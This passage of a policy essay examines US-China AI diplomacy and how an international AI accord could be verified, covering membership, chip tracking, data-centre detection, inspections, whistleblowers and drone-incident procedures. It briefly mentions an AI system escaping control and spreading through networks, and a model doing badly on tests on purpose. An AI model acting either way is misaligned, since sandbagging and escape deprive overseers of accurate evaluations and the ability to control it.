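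None of these commitments limits what either side may build. Bessent said in the same interview that competition would not affect the agreement, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The administration is therefore trying both to lead and to agree on some limits. These aims can be compatible, as they were for the superpowers in the 1970s. But Asia Times reports that Chinese commentators think Washington asked for AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. In the deterrence model, a rival that sees an offer to talk as weakness will ask for more.

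### Did wider forums help?

Washington and Beijing seem to have bypassed the UN in agreeing to set up their own incident channel, since the UN's directory of cyber contacts was already open to both. Three months earlier, in June, the United States had stayed away from the UN's meeting on military AI. When Bessent described the Shenzhen agreement, American diplomats in Geneva were resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons. ABC News reports that in October Robin Geiss of UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, cited the planned US-China alert system as a sign that concern about AI was crossing bloc lines.

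The promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons more plausibly grew out of wider talks. Britain, France and the United States brought their pledge of human control to the NPT review conference in 2022. The Seoul summit on responsible military AI included the idea in its text in September 2024, but China declined to endorse that text. Two months later, Xi accepted the principle in Lima. The wider meetings had made it familiar, but China agreed to it only in talks with the United States, the country whose promise it most wanted in return. China may also have objected to other parts of the Seoul text, so this sequence is only suggestive.

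The General Assembly's 2025 vote on nuclear command fits the same pattern, because the United States opposed the resolution a year after making its own promise to China.

Larger summits also gave the leaders occasions to meet. Biden and Xi met in California and Lima, and Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, because all three places were hosting summits of APEC, a forum of 21 Pacific economies. APEC didn't negotiate any of these promises, but its summits meant that neither president had to ask the other for a meeting.

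The channel also matters to countries outside it. If an AI system from an American or Chinese laboratory escaped control and spread through networks in Japan or Brazil, their governments would depend on Washington or Beijing to pass on the warning.

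## Who would have to join an AI accord, and how it could be checked

An accord between Washington and Beijing would leave out most of the countries that build drones and some that make essential parts for AI chips. An accord among all 193 UN members would include most of them, but *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) explains that larger groups find it harder to cooperate because bargaining takes longer and each government has more trouble telling who is cheating. Two states have one relationship to watch, the nine nuclear-armed states have 36, and 193 states have 18,528.

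Punishing cheats also gets harder when many victims share the harm. Suppose a victim loses 10 units by punishing a cheat but prevents 60 units of future harm. A lone victim gains 50 by acting. If 20 victims share the harm equally, whichever one acts loses 10 and saves itself only 3, so each waits for somebody else to act.

The political scientist Miles Kahler pointed out in 1992 that large negotiations have often worked, usually because a few powerful states did the hardest bargaining among themselves inside the larger body. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, however, argued in 1996 that governments keep most of their treaty promises because those promises require little beyond what they would have done anyway. Two years later they suggested starting with the few states that want a demanding agreement and admitting others once they are ready to accept its terms. Michael Gilligan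 objected in 2004 that adding members weakens an agreement only if all of them must accept the same limit. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, gives different duties to states with and without nuclear weapons.

The founding members of a military AI accord would have to be the states that fear each other's weapons, even if they are the least enthusiastic. Starting with the most eager states works better for trade or the environment than for military AI, because the governments that most want to limit autonomous weapons are not the ones whose weapons frighten their rivals.

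### Who holds what

Who would have to join an AI accord depends on what it covers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates nearly all of them, one Dutch company makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and two South Korean companies and one American company supply the fast memory.

| What the accord covers | Who controls it | Who would have to join |
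|---|---|---|
| New AI chips | Companies in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States, plus China's own industry | Those five |
| Large data centres | Mostly American companies, then Chinese ones | The United States, China and countries that host big sites |
| The most capable models | American and Chinese companies | The United States and China |
| Models already released for download | Anyone with a copy | No membership is wide enough |
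| Military drones | Dozens of armies and many armed groups | At least the main exporters, including China, Turkey, Iran and Israel |

UN talks open to every member state would still exclude Taiwan, whose government has the most direct control over chip production. Taiwan made over 90 percent of the world's advanced chips as of 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, but it is not a UN member, and China would refuse to let it sign as a state. Negotiators could work around this by placing duties on companies, or by having the United States enforce the rules through the American technology that TSMC uses.

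A count of each country's chips would also not show whose models were running on them. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that American chips and cloud services help Chinese models spread.

### A small deal that others can join

One compromise is for a few states to agree first and let others join later, as the three powers did with the test ban of 1963. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer in 1987. It also gave others a strong reason to join, by restricting trade in those chemicals with countries that had not. Every UN member has since joined.

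AI chips could serve the same purpose. Members would sell them to one another and refuse to sell to countries that stayed out. This would put more pressure on a middle-sized country that wants to build data centres than on China, which already faces American export controls and is building its own industry. For China, access to chips would have to be a reward for joining.

Countries that join later also get rules they did not write. Objections to such rules helped Russia win support for an open cyber forum in 2018. Inviting these countries to comment on drafts would help, but every concession to them could reopen the bargain between the founders.

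### Why AI is hard to check

Nerve gas has no civilian use, so an inspector who finds it has found a violation. Finding AI chips doesn't prove a violation, because the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. China's official policy of deliberately mixing civilian and military industry makes it very hard to verify what an imported chip is for, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026).

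Software is also easy to copy, so a government could delete a forbidden model in front of inspectors and keep another copy hidden. An inspector who learned enough about a drone's software to check that it obeyed a rule might also learn how to fool the drone.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judged which agreements states could check despite these problems. They made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that armed forces would use AI for secret work and that companies could spread training across many small sites.

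| Agreement | Could states check it now? | After five years of serious work? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Same |
| Pool resources for a common project | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Most work on how to check an AI accord focuses on large data centres, because the researchers worry mainly about superintelligence. The weapons most likely to alarm a rival army in the next few years are in the bottom row of the table.

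### Registering and locating chips

A registry would record each AI chip's serial number and follow it from the factory to a known data centre. This is practical for new chips because few companies make them. Older chips are harder to track, though Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect most of the rest to be traceable too, leaving around a million with no known owner.

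Chips also move after they are sold. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* includes an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. To detect this, a trusted server can send a chip a coded message and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than four milliseconds, the chip can be at most 400 kilometres away.

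*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates that the software would cost under $1 million to develop and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. It rates the method as highly effective but new. The method cannot find a chip in a crate, and a smuggler might hide a chip's location by slowing its replies or using unusually fast private lines. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is more cautious and warns of "significant shortcomings" that have had too little attention. Even so, in CSET's more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never caught more diverted chips per dollar than this method.

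Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to the nearest American embassy within 24 to 48 hours. A chip smuggled abroad would probably not get back in time. Data centres already replace a few broken chips every year, so this would add little work.

The objections are partly commercial. The American chip industry's association called tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but a congressman says that Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that it could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia fears losing foreign customers who suspect a hidden back door. The Chinese government also opposes location checks (Transformer, *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*). A bill to require them for exported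 chips was still part of the negotiations over the annual American defence bill in mid-November (Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026).

Such a law would track American chips abroad. An accord would also have to cover chips inside the United States and those Huawei makes in China. Neither government has offered to let the other count them.

### Finding and inspecting data centres

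Satellites can find big data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusually large for such a small building. The cooling for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program that examined satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

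Those figures assume that nobody is hiding the site, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could hide 100,000 chips under the sea, though only with great difficulty. Satellites would probably detect the construction, but the site would be much harder to find once it was built. A data center in an old mine would be easier to maintain, and its builders could pass the work off as ordinary mining.

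Whether this matters depends on where an accord sets its limit. The European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the limits in published proposals for international bans range from 10^24 to 10^27. The table shows roughly how long a hidden site would need to reach each limit, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

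| Limit (operations) | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^27 | 79 years | 8 years | 290 days |

A limit of 10^27 training operations looks enforceable, because breaking it would take either a huge site or many years, but a limit of 10^24 doesn't, because a site too small for satellites to recognise could break it in a month. The limit will also have to fall over time, as better algorithms let developers build equally dangerous models with fewer operations. None of these limits would affect software that recognises tanks for a drone, which can take far fewer operations to train.

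On-site inspectors can count chips by sampling. If 1 percent of the chips at a large site are missing or fake, a random check of 300 has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Inspectors have to switch on the chips they check, because fakes can look real. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme in which inspectors were shown dummy servers with real-looking serial numbers after the real ones had gone to China.

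Who inspects will depend on how many states join. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, studied 99 ways of checking compliance in 33 treaties. In two-party treaties, the parties' own inspectors did the checking 95 percent of the time, while wider treaties used an international body's inspectors in nearly half of cases. A wide AI accord would probably need such a body too, and it would struggle to hire AI experts, because international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Treaty members also tend not to demand a special inspection when a great power protects the suspected state, so Andersson Sundén and colleagues want unusual readings to trigger inspections automatically.

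### Reports from the hardware

Counting chips does not show what they are computing. One answer is to build a meter into each chip that counts its operations and stops the chip at a licensed limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a design that would use less than 1 percent of an H100's area, but nobody has a working prototype. Development would take 18 months to four years, and getting enough of the new chips into use would take another four years. If work started now, the meters would be widespread between 2032 and 2034.

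China would also have to trust a meter inside an American chip. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can check the full structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

They are more hopeful about separate devices on the network cables, which companies might design and install within months. Such a device would work roughly like this:

1. It records the data passing between chips and turns it into short codes that reveal nothing about the content.
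2. The owner declares what the chips were doing.
3. Inspectors choose a few periods at random, and the owner sends the original data for them to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard.
4. Computers there check that the data match the codes, rerun part of the work, and report only whether it fits the declaration and the rules.

With a device that fingerprints all data entering and leaving an AI cluster, the owner could keep its models secret but would risk exposure if it made a false declaration. Both sides would have to be sure that no unmonitored cable leaves the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers only a schematic design for such a device. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot on a single rack of chips, while a large data centre has thousands of racks, and the company has an obvious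 interest in the idea.

### Spies, whistleblowers and tests

Intelligence agencies can start checking compliance without anyone's permission. They may intercept a message about a secret site or recruit somebody who works there. But an agency may be unable to publish its evidence without exposing its source, so smaller members of an accord would have to take a great power's word for a violation. Breaking into a rival's data centre to check it also looks much like preparing to sabotage it.

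Arms control treaties have sometimes dealt with this by protecting certain kinds of spying. The treaties that Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied contain ten promises not to interfere with the other side's satellites and similar means, all in two-party agreements. An AI accord could include similar promises and list the protected methods.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes whistleblower programmes as one of the methods closest to ready, because they need no new technology. A hidden data centre needs builders, cooling technicians and researchers. If 500 people know about it and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a year, the chance that at least one does is over 99 percent. If each has a 0.1 percent chance, it falls to 39 percent. People in a dictatorship have more to fear from speaking up, so an American negotiator could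 fairly object that this method would probably expose American cheating more reliably than Chinese cheating. Promises of asylum and large rewards could narrow the gap.

Shared test results could show whether a model can, for example, help an amateur build a biological weapon. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), from an institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, warns that models' abilities are still growing faster than anyone's ability to test them. A model may also do badly on purpose, and the other side has to know that the tested model is the one in use. An army is very unlikely to share the results of its best targeting software. It might share how it tests for failures such as firing on a surrendering soldier, because that would give the other side little advantage.

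### Promises that need no inspector

A hotline needs no inspection because the caller knows at once if nobody answers. Shared definitions don't need inspection either. If Washington and Beijing had written down what counts as an AI "incident", or what "a human being involved" means, Scott Bessent could not have described the Shenzhen understanding in several ways.

These are confidence-building measures, which Fujimoto and Benz recommend for military AI. Agreements outside the nuclear talks offer useful precedents. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on signals and safe distances for their warships, and their navies met every year to review incidents. In 1989 they agreed on what to do if one side's forces accidentally strayed into the other's territory.

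Such measures work without inspectors because cheating on them gains little. This is mostly true of a pledge that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons, since no leader is known to want to give up that decision. But a pledge that a person will approve every drone strike would need checking, because an army that broke it could fire faster and its rival could not tell from outside.

Wide membership also has the fewest drawbacks for confidence-building measures. A standard message format becomes more useful with each state that adopts it, and no state has to give up a weapon to do so. The UN's directory of cyber contacts still lacks such a format.

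### A drone crosses the border

Suppose two blocs, A and B, face each other across a land border. An unarmed scout drone from A uses AI to navigate by matching the ground below to stored images. After jamming cuts its radio link, the drone matches a river valley to the wrong image and crosses into B. A missile base lies 30 kilometres ahead, about ten minutes away at the drone's speed.

| Minute | No agreed procedure | Agreed procedure |
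|---|---|---|
| 2 | A's operator reports a lost link to a superior | The drone broadcasts an agreed distress code, and A's duty officer calls B's |
| 4 | B's radar crew sees an aircraft heading for the base and cannot tell whether it is armed | B learns that it is an unarmed scout and that A will not object if B shoots it down |
| 8 | B shoots it down and moves its missile launchers out of the base, in case more drones follow | B shoots it down and leaves the launchers where they are |
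| 30 | A's image-analysis software reports that B may be preparing to fire, and A puts its bombers on alert | The duty officers arrange to examine the wreckage together |

B destroys the drone either way, but the procedure prevents the launcher movement that frightened A more than losing the drone did.

A's notice helps only if B has some reason to believe it. Suppose B starts with a 10 percent suspicion that the drone is the beginning of an attack. Suppose also that A would send a notice nine times in ten after a real accident, and three times in ten if it were attacking. A notice then lowers B's suspicion to 3.6 percent. If A would send a notice equally often in both cases, the suspicion stays at 10 percent. The notice is more convincing if A also permits B to shoot the drone down, because an attacker would be giving up its own weapon.

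Once a procedure for giving notice exists, B becomes more suspicious if no notice comes. With the same numbers, its suspicion rises to 44 percent. This is a danger with AI because a drone that flies without a radio link may stray without its operator knowing. The distress code therefore has to be automatic, and A has to test it as carefully as it would test a weapon.

Two cases suggest that notices help but are not always necessary. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile that landed in Pakistan. The two armies had a hotline, yet India did not publicly admit the mistake for two days. Pakistan protested but did not fire back, perhaps because the missile carried no live warhead and killed nobody. In September 2025, when about 20 Russian drones entered Poland, Belarus warned the Polish military that stray drones were on their way. The warning helped Poland's air defences prepare,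 and Poland's top general called it useful, but Poland still accused Russia of sending the drones on purpose.

### Do unverifiable rules bind only the honest?

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 gives sceptics a strong example. The United States had already given up its germ weapons. The Soviet Union signed the ban, which had no inspectors, and then secretly built the largest germ weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. Russia admitted to it only in 1992. A country could also secretly break a military AI treaty that had no checks, and a software project would need far fewer people.

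Defenders of partial checks reply that a cheat has to evade them for as long as the project lasts. If spies, satellites and whistleblowers together have a 30 percent chance of finding a hidden data centre in a given year, they have an 83 percent chance over five years. Even if they find nothing, the need to hide makes the project slower and more expensive. But the checks don't work well against a short project. If the data centre already exists, the chance of catching a one-month training run, at the same rate, is only about 3 percent.

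The sceptics' objection barely applies to hotlines and notices, because the honest side gives up no weapons by using them. They can still do harm if they make a government less watchful, or if a rival uses false notices to excuse repeated deliberate intrusions. A shared record of incidents would help, because a fifth reported accident near the same missile base would be hard to believe.

A government can accept an unverified ban on a weapon if it would still be safe were its rival to cheat. The United States could tolerate Soviet cheating on the germ weapons ban because its nuclear weapons still deterred an attack. A ban on software that finds mobile missile launchers probably doesn't meet this condition, because a state that relies on those launchers to deter an attack could lose them to a rival that kept the software.
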